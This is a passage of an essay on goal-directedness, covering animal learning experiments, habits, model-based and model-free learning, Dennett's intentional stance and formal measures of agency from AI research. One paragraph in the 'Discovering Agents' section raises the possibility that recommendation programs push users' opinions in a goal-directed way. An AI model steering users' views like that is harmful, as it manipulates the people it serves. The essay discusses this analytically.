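Some of the experimental chicks ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell, so slowness does not explain their failure. When Hershberger switched the motor off on the last day, all groups reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials. He was testing Powers's theory that organisms control what they perceive, and concluded that an approaching chick selects what it wants to see growing larger, while its legs respond automatically. Approaching the cup thus requires only error sensing, and reversing the effect makes the chick behave like the thermostat with crossed wires.

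One experimental chick, No. 3, succeeded on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. It stretched its neck, looked above the cup and stepped sideways until a piece of shiny tape was straight ahead. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. This chick may have learned that a particular series of steps led to food, although its ordinary approach remained just as rigid.

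The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to using the chicks as evidence against a belief. The experimental chicks reached the cup on about 30 per cent of trials, which might be often enough to keep them believing that approaching food works. Heyes and Dickinson replied by citing a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal for food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pigeon eventually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, which made it start pecking again. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking caused food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief, but it restored the pecking. The argument works well for the pigeon, but it is less clear that the chicks' behaviour followed the same cycle, since most of the chicks whose surroundings also moved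 seldom reached the cup at all.

### Habits

In 1982 Adams reported that rats can fail the devaluation test after more training. He made the food repulsive to some rats after 100 rewarded lever presses and to others after 500. The rats with less training then pressed less than rats whose food had not lost its value, while those with more training pressed just as much. Psychologists in this field call behaviour *goal-directed* if it changes with the value of its outcome or with what the action does, and a *habit* if it does not. On a common account, a reward gradually strengthens a direct link from a situation to a response, so the sight of the lever eventually triggers pressing without any thought of food.

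Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of training. In the 1980s, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats extensively on different actions with different outcomes and found that devaluing an outcome still reduced the matching action. The reward schedule also matters. On a *ratio* schedule, each press has a given chance of earning food, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns about twice as much. On an *interval* schedule, food becomes available after some time and the next press collects it, so pressing faster soon earns almost nothing extra. Dickinson suggested in 1985 that habits form when an animal experiences little correlation between how fast it acts and how often it gets a reward. This should happen sooner on interval schedules, but eventually on ratio schedules too, because a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences what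 happens when it slows down.

Dickinson and two colleagues found support for this idea in young children, who performed actions to watch video clips. Some children practised with two actions available, while others practised with only one available at a time. The researchers then showed one clip until the children were tired of it. The first group switched to the action for the other clip, but the second group chose both equally, although they had performed the actions equally often. Dickinson's explanation is that a child with only one option has few occasions when it does nothing and gets nothing.

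Rats on ratio schedules do not always develop the habits that this theory predicts. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control of lever pressing appeared to grow with training. Interval schedules do not always produce habits either. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned to press one of two levers depending on a signal. During the last three training sessions, one signal led to rewards only half the times it appeared, and pressing in its presence came under goal-directed control. An animal may pay attention to the outcome again once the reward becomes uncertain.

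The effect of overtraining is also hard to reproduce in people, so Adams's result cannot be assumed to hold for them. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that extended training made people less sensitive to devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce this effect, using variants of four published tasks. A preregistered experiment by four laboratories, reported by Pool and colleagues in 2022, found no overall effect of the amount of training, though exploratory analyses suggested that the effect might depend on how stressed the participants were. People have habits outside the laboratory, but a few days of pressing keys may not be enough to produce them, and participants who notice that the rewards have changed may think before they respond.

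### Model-based and model-free learning

The computational neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan connected these findings with a distinction from computer science. In *Uncertainty-based Competition between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control* (2005), they proposed that the brain has two ways of choosing actions. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value from the current value of its outcomes. A *model-free* learner stores only how good each action has turned out to be.

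Suppose a rat turns left to reach a room with sucrose, worth 10 to it, or right to reach a room with grain, worth 6. After training, a model-free learner stores a value of 10 for the left turn and the left room, and 6 for the right turn and the right room. It does not store which food is in which room. The experimenter then feeds the rat sucrose somewhere else, makes it ill, and lets it taste sucrose again so that it learns the sucrose is now worth nothing to it.

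The model-based learner works out that turning left leads to sucrose, which is worth 0, and that turning right leads to grain, which is worth 6. It turns right on the first trial. The model-free learner still has the stored values of 10 and 6, so it turns left. It can correct its values only by acting. Suppose that each correction moves a stored value V halfway towards the value V′ at the next step:

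V ← V + 0.5(V′ − V).

| Trial | Choice | Value of left turn afterwards | Value of left room afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Left | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Left | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | Right | 5 | 1.25 |

On the first trial, the left turn leads to a room that still has a stored value of 10, so the value of the turn does not change. The room's value falls to 5 only when the rat finds the worthless sucrose, and this lower value reduces the value of the left turn on the next trial. By the fourth trial, the left turn is worth less than the right, so the rat switches to turning right.

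The correction depends on whether the results after the action were better or worse than expected. The model-free learner therefore, loosely speaking, senses the effects of its actions, but it does not know which outcome each action produces.

Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain relies on whichever system gives the more certain estimate. Early in training, the model-based system makes better use of the little experience available. But its calculations stay somewhat inaccurate because they must cover several future steps, while the stored values become more reliable with practice. This would explain why Adams's rats became insensitive after 500 rewarded presses. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argued in *Habits Without Values* (2019) that an animal could also form habits without stored values, just by repeating what it has done before. The devaluation test alone cannot distinguish these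 explanations, because both predict that the rat will keep pressing.

### Whether an association is enough

One objection is that rats could pass both tests without having beliefs. A rat might press the lever only because it is attracted to things that remind it of food. Once the food is repulsive, the lever would lose its attraction. To rule this out, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats in 1996 to push a single pole in two directions, each for a different food. After they devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. The pole was the same for both foods, so the rats must have connected the foods with what they did.

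The connection could still be an association, so that thinking of pushing left brings a certain food to mind. Associative theories can also explain contingency degradation. If water often comes without a press, the box becomes a good predictor of water, and pressing adds little to the prediction. Adams and Dickinson discussed their result in terms of whether the rat's associations include the food. The associative explanation is a good reason not to call the rat's state a *belief that pressing causes food*. It doesn't count against action-outcome knowledge, because the controller with a list of effects has that knowledge without any concept of causation.

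Another objection is that the tests may miss slower or partial sensitivity to outcomes. Devaluation tests without food show what the animal does before it can relearn anything, when the model-free learner would still turn left. After a few more trials in which it can relearn, it turns right, so a habit can adapt to its outcome in time. A count of all presses can also hide a mixture of habitual and goal-directed responses. In experiments with people who responded in bursts, devaluation affected the responses within a burst but not how often bursts began. Starting a burst may therefore be a habit while continuing it is goal-directed, in which case a single label for the whole behaviour would be wrong.

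### Whether a habit still serves a goal

Someone who stops at a red light without thinking acts from habit but still has a purpose. Castelfranchi (2022) gives this example in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, noting that stopping was a real decision when the driver was learning and becomes one again if an ambulance sounds its siren behind the car. In his account, goal-driven action starts when the agent compares the goal with the world and looks for a way to close the gap. Habitual action starts when a situation triggers it, together with an expectation of its result, through what he calls an *anticipatory classifier*. A driver who brakes out of habit expects the car to slow down, and success strengthens the connection between situation and action. A third group of behaviours has useful effects that the agent does not represent at all, which he calls mere functions.

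Describing a habit as behaviour with no end is therefore too simple. The overtrained rat might expect food when it presses, but the expectation does not make it check whether it still wants the food. On Wright's historical account, the rat still presses for the sake of food, because pressing became established by tending to produce food. That is odd if the rat would refuse the food, so the history explains why the rat has the habit better than what it is after now. The driver is different because braking still serves something the driver wants, and the siren can make that purpose guide what the driver does again.

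### Purposive action without awareness of reasons

In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001), the philosopher Stephen Butterfill uses the rat experiments to separate acting for a purpose from acting because one is aware of a reason. He argues that philosophers have given two accounts of what explains an action because there are two kinds of action to explain. On the first account, an action's reasons depend on the conditions under which it normally achieves its purpose. He thinks this account fits actions that people and animals perform without considering why they should. People who run for a departing bus, for example, may not have considered whether they hope to reach it in time or to make the driver notice them. On the second account, the reasons depend on the agent's state of mind, which he thinks fits actions that people and animals perform partly because they are aware of their reasons.

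In Butterfill's simplified version of an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution, then becomes ill and develops an aversion to the solution. When it returns to the lever, it presses as vigorously as before, and it stops only after encountering the sugar again. Butterfill argues that an association with something the rat is averse to should have reduced its pressing as soon as it returned to the lever. He concludes that the rat presses in order to get sugar until it discovers that it dislikes sugar. Since rats are unlikely to think about their reasons, there must be purposive action without awareness of reasons.

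Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less before any food came, which seems to contradict this. But researchers have often paired a food with illness several times. Unlike Butterfill's rat, a rat given this treatment tastes the food again after it has first been ill, so it can discover its aversion before the test.

The simplified experiment Butterfill describes doesn't rule out a habit. A rat that pressed the lever automatically would also press vigorously at first, and it might stop because pressing had just produced something unpleasant. To rule this out, experimenters have to let some rats taste the sugar again away from the lever, then test all the rats without sugar. Balleine and Dickinson did this in 1991, and the rats that had retasted the sugar pressed less than the others. This result supports Butterfill's conclusion better than the simplified experiment does.

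Butterfill's example of the other kind of action is Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger Ayesha although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom's action has a purpose but is irrational by his own standards. Butterfill thinks an account based on normal conditions for success cannot explain this, because such conditions always count in favour of an action. A defender of that account could reply that Tom shows off because showing off has impressed other people in the past. Tom's awareness of a reason not to overtake makes him irrational but doesn't stop him, so the example gives little evidence that such awareness changes what people do.

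## Attributing goals from outside

Heyes and Dickinson treated a rat's behaviour as evidence for a belief and a desire inside the rat. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for a less demanding criterion, on which a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On this view, we can attribute a goal to a system without first finding out whether it perceives how its actions bear on that goal.

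### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he called stances. From the *physical stance*, we predict what a thermostat will do using its materials and the laws of physics. For example, a metal strip will bend as it cools and close an electrical contact. From the *design stance*, we assume that the thermostat works as its maker intended, so we predict that it will turn on the heater below 19.5 degrees. From the *intentional stance*, we reason that it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes that the room is at 15, and will therefore turn on the heater.

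The intentional stance is riskier than the others but needs much less information. Someone playing chess against a computer may know nothing about its circuits or its program but can still expect it to save its queen.

For Dennett, an attribution is true if it belongs to the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour. A system isn't an agent just because we can describe it as one. He joked that a lectern could count as a rational agent that believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there. The description fits, but we learn nothing new about lecterns from it.

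The thermostat is a borderline case. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, report that Dennett called it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. It has at most a few "beliefs", such as that the room is too cold, and even these have little content. Nothing in the switch makes its state a belief about heat, since the same switch could be connected to a water tank to control the water level.

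The intentional explanation also includes a step that the thermostat lacks. We predict that the thermostat will turn on the heater because it wants a warmer room and believes that heating warms rooms. If its wires are crossed, we can say that it falsely believes the heater still works, but it will never correct this belief. Before the wires were crossed, our prediction succeeded only because the connection we assumed between heating and warmth happened to hold.

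### Tables, puppets and real patterns

A common objection to the intentional stance is that two systems could behave identically although only one of them has a mind. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and only looks replies up. In 1983 Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body that a computer on Mars controls by radio. The intentional stance predicts the behaviour of the machine and the radio-controlled body as well as it predicts a person's, so it seems to attribute beliefs and goals to them too.

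Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. For example, a picture of black and white stripes might have a few dots of the wrong colour. "Ten stripes, with one dot in a hundred wrong" is much shorter than a list of all the dots, although it doesn't identify the wrong ones. Beliefs and desires similarly give a short, imperfect description of what people do. A scientist who could predict the movement of every particle in a person's body without using these concepts would miss a real pattern.

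The behaviour of Block's machine and Peacocke's puppet has the same pattern, however they produce it. A defender of Dennett can therefore accept the attributions, or add that nobody could build so large a table. But we cannot tell from the pattern which system has the goal. If the radio link to Mars breaks, the puppet collapses, so it seems more accurate to attribute the goals to the puppet and its controller together. Most people would likewise credit the sensible replies to whoever filled in the table.

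### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two descriptions of a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A *device* description states directly how the system responds to its inputs. An *agent* description states a goal and assumes that the system usually acts in the best way to reach it. If the descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

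P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability that the descriptions of that kind, taken together, gave to the behaviour before anyone observed it.

The test world is a grid with four coloured balloons and a triangle that can move in four directions. A device reacts only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, it can encounter 24 situations. An agent heads for one of the balloons.

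In a simplified version of the comparison, the triangle makes no mistakes and takes the single best route to the red balloon. Under the agent description, only the colour of the balloon has to be right, so the route has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle meets five different situations along the way, the reaction to each has to be right under the device description, so the route has a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 0.996. On a straight route where it meets only one situation, both descriptions give 1/4, so the probability that it is an agent is one half.

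The thermostat resembles the straight route, since "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. By contrast, the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A full description of the network as a device would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

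Whether an observer classes a system as an agent or a device also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. If observers measure only program length, a device program can describe any agent by including a planner and a goal, which adds a fixed amount to its length. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also counting the program's running time. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

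None of this requires the system to register what its actions do. A network that only reacts to board positions can score highly, and so could a system that succeeds by accident.

### Reading beliefs and goals into any behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a criterion for when an observer can consistently attribute beliefs and a goal to a system. It describes the system by a policy, which gives the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs and outputs. The observer imagines an environment that reacts to these outputs and sometimes produces a "success" signal, which the system cannot see. This environment represents both the beliefs and the goal attributed to the system. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance of achieving success at least once in that environment.

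Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. An observer can attribute to it the belief that heating warms the room and the goal of reaching 20 degrees. Another observer can attribute to it the belief that it can succeed only by switching the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, whatever happens to the temperature. The thermostat acts optimally under either interpretation.

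This trick works for every system whose outputs are not random. McGregor and colleagues prove that for any such system there is an imagined environment in which its policy is the only optimal one, because any departure from it makes success impossible. A partly random policy can't be the only optimal one, but it still has trivial interpretations. For example, if success is equally likely whatever the system does, everything it does is optimal.

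McGregor and colleagues also show that an observer may always update the beliefs attributed to a system as if it had learned that it had *not* yet succeeded. Suppose that a robot has to water a plant at least once. Its first attempt works nine times out of ten, but the robot cannot tell whether it worked. Button A will then water the plant if the first attempt worked, but only button B will if it failed. The robot should press B, because watering the plant again would add nothing. Under this update, the robot counts as believing that its first attempt failed, although it probably worked.

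These results show that consistency is far too weak a test for having a goal. McGregor and colleagues recognise this, and say their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. For a system whose only attributable "goal" is to do exactly what it does, the stance is no more useful than it is for the lectern.

### Measuring how much a goal helps prediction

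MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure this usefulness on a scale. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. Because a goal-directed system may be clumsy, they consider every level of success that it could have. For each level, they find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in all other ways. The measure, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, uses whichever of these policies, π*, best predicts the system:

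MEG = max E[log π*(action | observation) − log(1/n)].

Here n is the number of available actions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so its average logarithm is

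0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

The score is zero if the system cannot affect the goal, so the measure requires a connection between the system's actions and the goal, but it does not require the system to perceive that connection. A thermostat that can heat or cool, and always chooses correctly, scores 0.69 per choice. If its wires are crossed, it always makes the wrong choice and still scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that perfectly avoiding a goal counts as much as perfectly pursuing it, since either is unlikely to be an accident, and say that avoidance could be given a negative score. That would distinguish the two thermostats, but they differ in their wiring, not in what they perceive.

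Their experiments used a grid in which an agent had to reach a corner while avoiding a cliff, and wind sometimes blew it off course. They computed the best policy for goal regions of different sizes. The policy's score over the whole task was 37.8 when the goal was one square, 21.4 when it was two and 16.8 when it was three, but it rose slightly to 18.9 when the goal was four squares. When a goal is easier to reach, reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

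MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures how much evidence a chosen set of variables provides for a goal, and that it depends heavily on which variables are chosen. Any deterministic system can get the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, which is another form of McGregor and colleagues' result. The score also covers only the situations in which researchers observe the system, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour there get the same score, even if they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

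### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit does qualify, since it would set different prices if its customers cared more about cost and it knew this.

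This is close to an experimental version of De Florio's two criteria. A system that changes its policy when the effects of its actions change must somehow be detecting those effects, which meets the first criterion. If the policy change also serves the goal, the system meets the second.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is again a mouse, which stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

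0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the chances swap, and a mouse that knows this should try to go left in order to end up on the right. It should also try to go left if the ice stays the same and the cheese is usually on the left.

To describe such experiments, Kenton and colleagues give each variable in a causal model a partner called a *mechanism*, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for the mouse's position, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice. Putting the mouse in the left square once changes its position without changing either mechanism. Making the ice more slippery for a long series of trials changes a mechanism and gives the mouse time to learn. If its policy then changes too, there is a causal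 link from the slipperiness to the policy.

Many things respond to their surroundings, so two further checks are needed to find out whether the system responds *for the sake of* an outcome:

- Researchers cut the choice off from its effects. If the mouse's choice makes no difference to where it ends up, it has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves. A policy that changed anyway would not be changing for the sake of the cheese.
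- They cut a possible goal off from whatever it leads to. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop responding to the ice. Its position therefore matters only as a means. Getting cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so the procedure labels it as the goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds exactly the decisions and goals in a model under certain assumptions. These include that agents choose the best policy after every change, and that only decisions respond to changes in the way the checks look for. The proof thus shows how to find agents if adapting in this way is what distinguishes them, but it doesn't show that it is.

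The test can also separate a side effect from what a system is trying to bring about. Some researchers worried that recommendation programs might push users towards extreme views, because such users are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the program for clicks predicted by a model of the user, not for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers build this model from past data about users, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, which in turn changes the program's policy. By their test, the program could still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

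#### The test on a thermostat

If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, a plain thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent. Their test requires more than perception and apperception as De Florio used the terms, since he attributed both to a thermostat.

It is harder to judge whether the thermostat that reverses its output whenever the error has grown adapts. Its complete rule, including the instruction to reverse, never changes, but the part that turns the current temperature into a command does. Kenton and colleagues' mouse learns over many rounds, and they treat its behaviour within a round, once it has finished learning, as its policy. By this convention, the reversing thermostat adapts to the crossed wires after one bad step.

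However, the thermostat seems to fail the check that cuts off its effects. When the heater is unplugged, the thermostat reverses its output at every step if the room drifts away from 20 degrees, but not if the room drifts towards 20 degrees. Its policy therefore responds to changes that its output did nothing to cause. To pass, it would need the strict version of effect sensing.

A system must also be able to find out about the change. A controller with a stored list of effects will adapt if it can correct the list from experience, but not if the list is fixed. Kenton and colleagues note that this condition is easy to meet with people, because we can tell them. When an animal fails to adapt, we may not know whether it is unable to change its behaviour or hasn't noticed the change.

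Hershberger's experiment with the retreating food cup was a test of this kind. Most of the chicks failed it, but chick No. 3 learned to sidestep and passed. The test is easier to pass than the devaluation tests on rats because the system can learn from the new results. A model-free learner, which stores only how good each action has turned out to be, would pass after enough trials. Passing therefore does not show that a system has action-outcome knowledge.

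#### The device or its designer

An engineer who knew the heater would cool the room would have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. They think simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and that people looking for goal-directed behaviour should often include this process.

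This agrees with Wright's view that a missile can owe its goal to its engineers. It also explains why the thermostat's behaviour fits its purpose so well. But by the same reasoning, a rubber plug and the plumber who cut it to size together count as an agent, since the plumber would have cut a larger plug for a wider pipe. The plug itself does no more than the rock. A device and its designer can pass the test together, but that doesn't show what the device perceives.

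The difference matters if the world changes after the designer has left. If someone crosses the wires ten years after the thermostat was installed, the designer's ability to adapt will not keep the room warm. De Florio's criteria concern what the system itself perceives and adjusts, so we should apply them to the device alone. Including the designer makes more sense if we want to explain why the device does what it does, or predict what its manufacturer's next model will do.

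The choice of variables affects the verdict even when designers are not in question. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, which determines whether its readings are correct. If a model includes all three variables, the procedure identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, and the goal if it omits the readings. All three verdicts describe the same production process reasonably well.

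Another problem, raised by MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, is that the definition does not specify which variables are mechanisms. Researchers can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure will find an agent in one version but not the other. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using ordinary causal models, and they prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. They concede, though, that testing how a system responds to changes might distinguish its true goals from those that merely fit its past behaviour.

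### The argument that goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from such difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

They first criticise measures based on behaviour. If a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, every path is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, its choices are again no evidence of whether it wants to reach the hole. A defender of these measures can reply that these are bad experiments. MacDermott and colleagues state that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that there is no goal. Kenton and colleagues would put cheese in the grid, move it around, and see whether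 the mouse's policy changed.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is more fundamental. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and one can always add a further condition to the description of its goal. This is the same problem as Scheffler's cat at the mousehole. Experiments can settle many of these questions, for example by offering the mouse some other food, but not all of them. However, if two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about, we may not need to choose between them.

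Goals are also harder to attribute when agents interact. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on how the other will choose, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits what researchers can compute in practice, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what goals the mice have. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. Kenton and colleagues' models allow several agents whose policies depend on one another, but they don't reduce the amount of calculation.

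Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem either, because different systems can pursue the same goal with quite different internal states. A goal may also depend on something outside the system, as when a mouse looks for cheese but registers only that it is looking for something yellow.

To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, but acknowledge that their classifiers may have been the wrong kind.

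The experiment is weak evidence about goals. The networks sorted data points and did not act on any environment, so it is doubtful that they had goals. The information about the task must also have been in the weights, because one could recover it by running each network on examples from both tasks and seeing which it sorted correctly. The result shows only that these classifiers couldn't identify the task directly from the weights, which is a good reason to be careful with such methods.

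A defender can accept that the observer chooses the variables and still deny that the answer is subjective. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we choose, we can get it wrong. Likewise, once we decide to test the thermostat without its designer and to change the heater's wiring, it is a fact that the thermostat does not adapt. Rajcic and Søgaard take Dennett's view to rule out objective measurement, but he also thought that the patterns visible from the intentional stance are real.

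Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear. They would prefer to place several agents in realistic simulations and watch how features such as persistence arise, without deciding in advance what any agent wants. But to say that an agent persists, an observer has to say what it persists in doing, which means choosing which outcomes to track.

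## Action without perception, and action that requires self-knowledge

Philosophers of action usually start from the agent instead of an observer. They ask how something a person does, such as raising her arm, differs from something that merely happens to her, such as her arm going up because someone tickles her in her sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the most widespread answer is that certain mental states cause the action. Donald Davidson gave the best-known version in 1963. On this view, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes going there will get him one.

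Larry's belief is action-outcome knowledge, so on this view anyone who acts meets a fairly strong form of De Florio's first criterion. Some philosophers think this requirement is too strong, because spiders and even amoebae act. Others think Larry must also know what he is doing while he does it.

### Frankfurt's spider

Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that a spider can act without having any intentions. When a spider walks across a table, it directly controls its legs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the movements have a purpose for the spider. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls, they may move in the same way, but the spider isn't walking. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture notes, reconstructs the argument like this:

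1. Some of a spider's movements are its own actions, and others merely happen to it.
2. People's movements divide in just the same way.
3. A spider neither intends anything nor deliberates.
4. So intention is not what separates the two in spiders (from 1 and 3).
5. So intention is not what separates them in people either (from 2 and 4).

Premise 3 may be false. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we are sure that spiders lack intentions, and some jumping spiders reach their prey by detours during which they cannot see it, which looks rather like planning. But Frankfurt could have chosen a simpler animal. The step from 4 to 5 is easier to resist. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, and flying differs from falling in the same way for both, but engines keep aeroplanes in the air and birds have none. Similarly, intention might make the difference in people and something simpler might make it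 in spiders. The argument does show that not all actions involve intention.

Frankfurt thought that actions have *guidance* in common. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may not touch the controls for a while, but she is still guiding the car if she is ready to correct its course. To do this, she must detect when the car is going off course, so guidance requires at least the ability to sense errors.

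A case that Davidson raised against his own theory suggests that human intentional action requires guidance too. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he did not let go intentionally. Several philosophers have therefore added a feedback condition, which the climber fails because his hand would have moved the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch that made letting go pointless.

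However, feedback alone doesn't make a movement the agent's own. A person's pupils widen when the light fades and narrow when it returns, which keeps the light inside the eye within a useful range. Frankfurt regarded this movement as purposive but thought a mechanism in the person guides it, not the person. The pupil reflex detects and corrects errors at least as well as a thermostat does, so anyone who accepts Frankfurt's view needs a further criterion to distinguish an agent from its parts.

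### Burge on primitive agency

Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019) explains that Tyler Burge, in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), starts from clear examples of action, such as eating, navigating and mating. On his account, swimming is an action whether a person, a fish or a single-celled paramecium does it. Burge describes action as functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, which comes from its "central behavioral capacities" and not purely from its subsystems. Muscle spasms and the small jumps of the eyes are not behaviour, because they belong only to a part of the organism. Shivering, coughing and a deer's freezing in the headlights are behaviour of the whole animal but not actions, because they come from peripheral systems.

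Burge uses "perception" in a much more demanding sense than De Florio, so his claim that such creatures act without perceiving is less of a challenge to De Florio than it sounds. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's 2010 book, *Origins of Objectivity*, reports that he sees a sharp natural division between perceiving and merely sensing. On this view, an amoeba senses light but does not perceive it. It could still register how far it is from a goal, and so meet the weakest reading of De Florio's criterion.

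Some of Burge's primitive actions may not meet even that reading. He accepts that at the lowest level, acting may be "just reaction". An animal that contracts whenever something touches it reacts without measuring any error. So does a frog when it strikes at a fly, and the 1943 paper placed that strike outside teleological behaviour. An organism may therefore act without pursuing a goal by feedback, which is a reason to distinguish the two.

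Pollon objects that Burge never explains what central behavioural capacities are. They might be capacities of the central nervous system, but a paramecium, which Burge counts as acting, has none, and coughing, which he excludes, depends on the brainstem. Pollon argues that all behaviour counts as action on the straightforward biological interpretations, and that if Burge adjusts the idea to fit his examples, he brings back the mental representations he wanted to do without.

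In Pollon's own account, basic agency is movement towards the best overall place to be, given needs that often compete. The water flea *Daphnia pulex* does this when it uses several senses to move up and down in a lake over the course of a day. The account would exclude coughing, which doesn't move the animal to another place. Unfortunately, it also seems to exclude raising an arm to vote.

Fulda holds that bacteria are too adaptive to count as mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinking agents have. He defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that a situation offers, and argues that this capacity does not require cognition. His account, like Burge's, allows a bacterium to act without knowing what its swimming achieves.

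### Dretske on whose reason it is

Fred Dretske thought that thermostats and creatures with purely inborn responses lack something important. In work from the 1980s and 1990s, he distinguished the event that triggers a movement from whatever explains why it triggers that movement. In a thermostat, the bending of a metal strip triggers the heater. The strip has this effect because an engineer, knowing that its bending indicates a falling temperature, connected it to the heater. What the strip indicates was the engineer's reason for connecting it, not the thermostat's reason for turning on the heater.

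Learning changes this. Suppose a bird eats a bitter butterfly, becomes ill and then avoids butterflies with that pattern. The sight of the pattern now makes the bird turn away because eating such a butterfly made it ill. This connection comes from the bird's own experience rather than from a designer, so Dretske would say that the bird has a reason of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the requirement as a learned response whose operations have been shaped by experience. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, treats Dretske's account as a theory of minimal agency, the most basic distinction between agents and non-agents.

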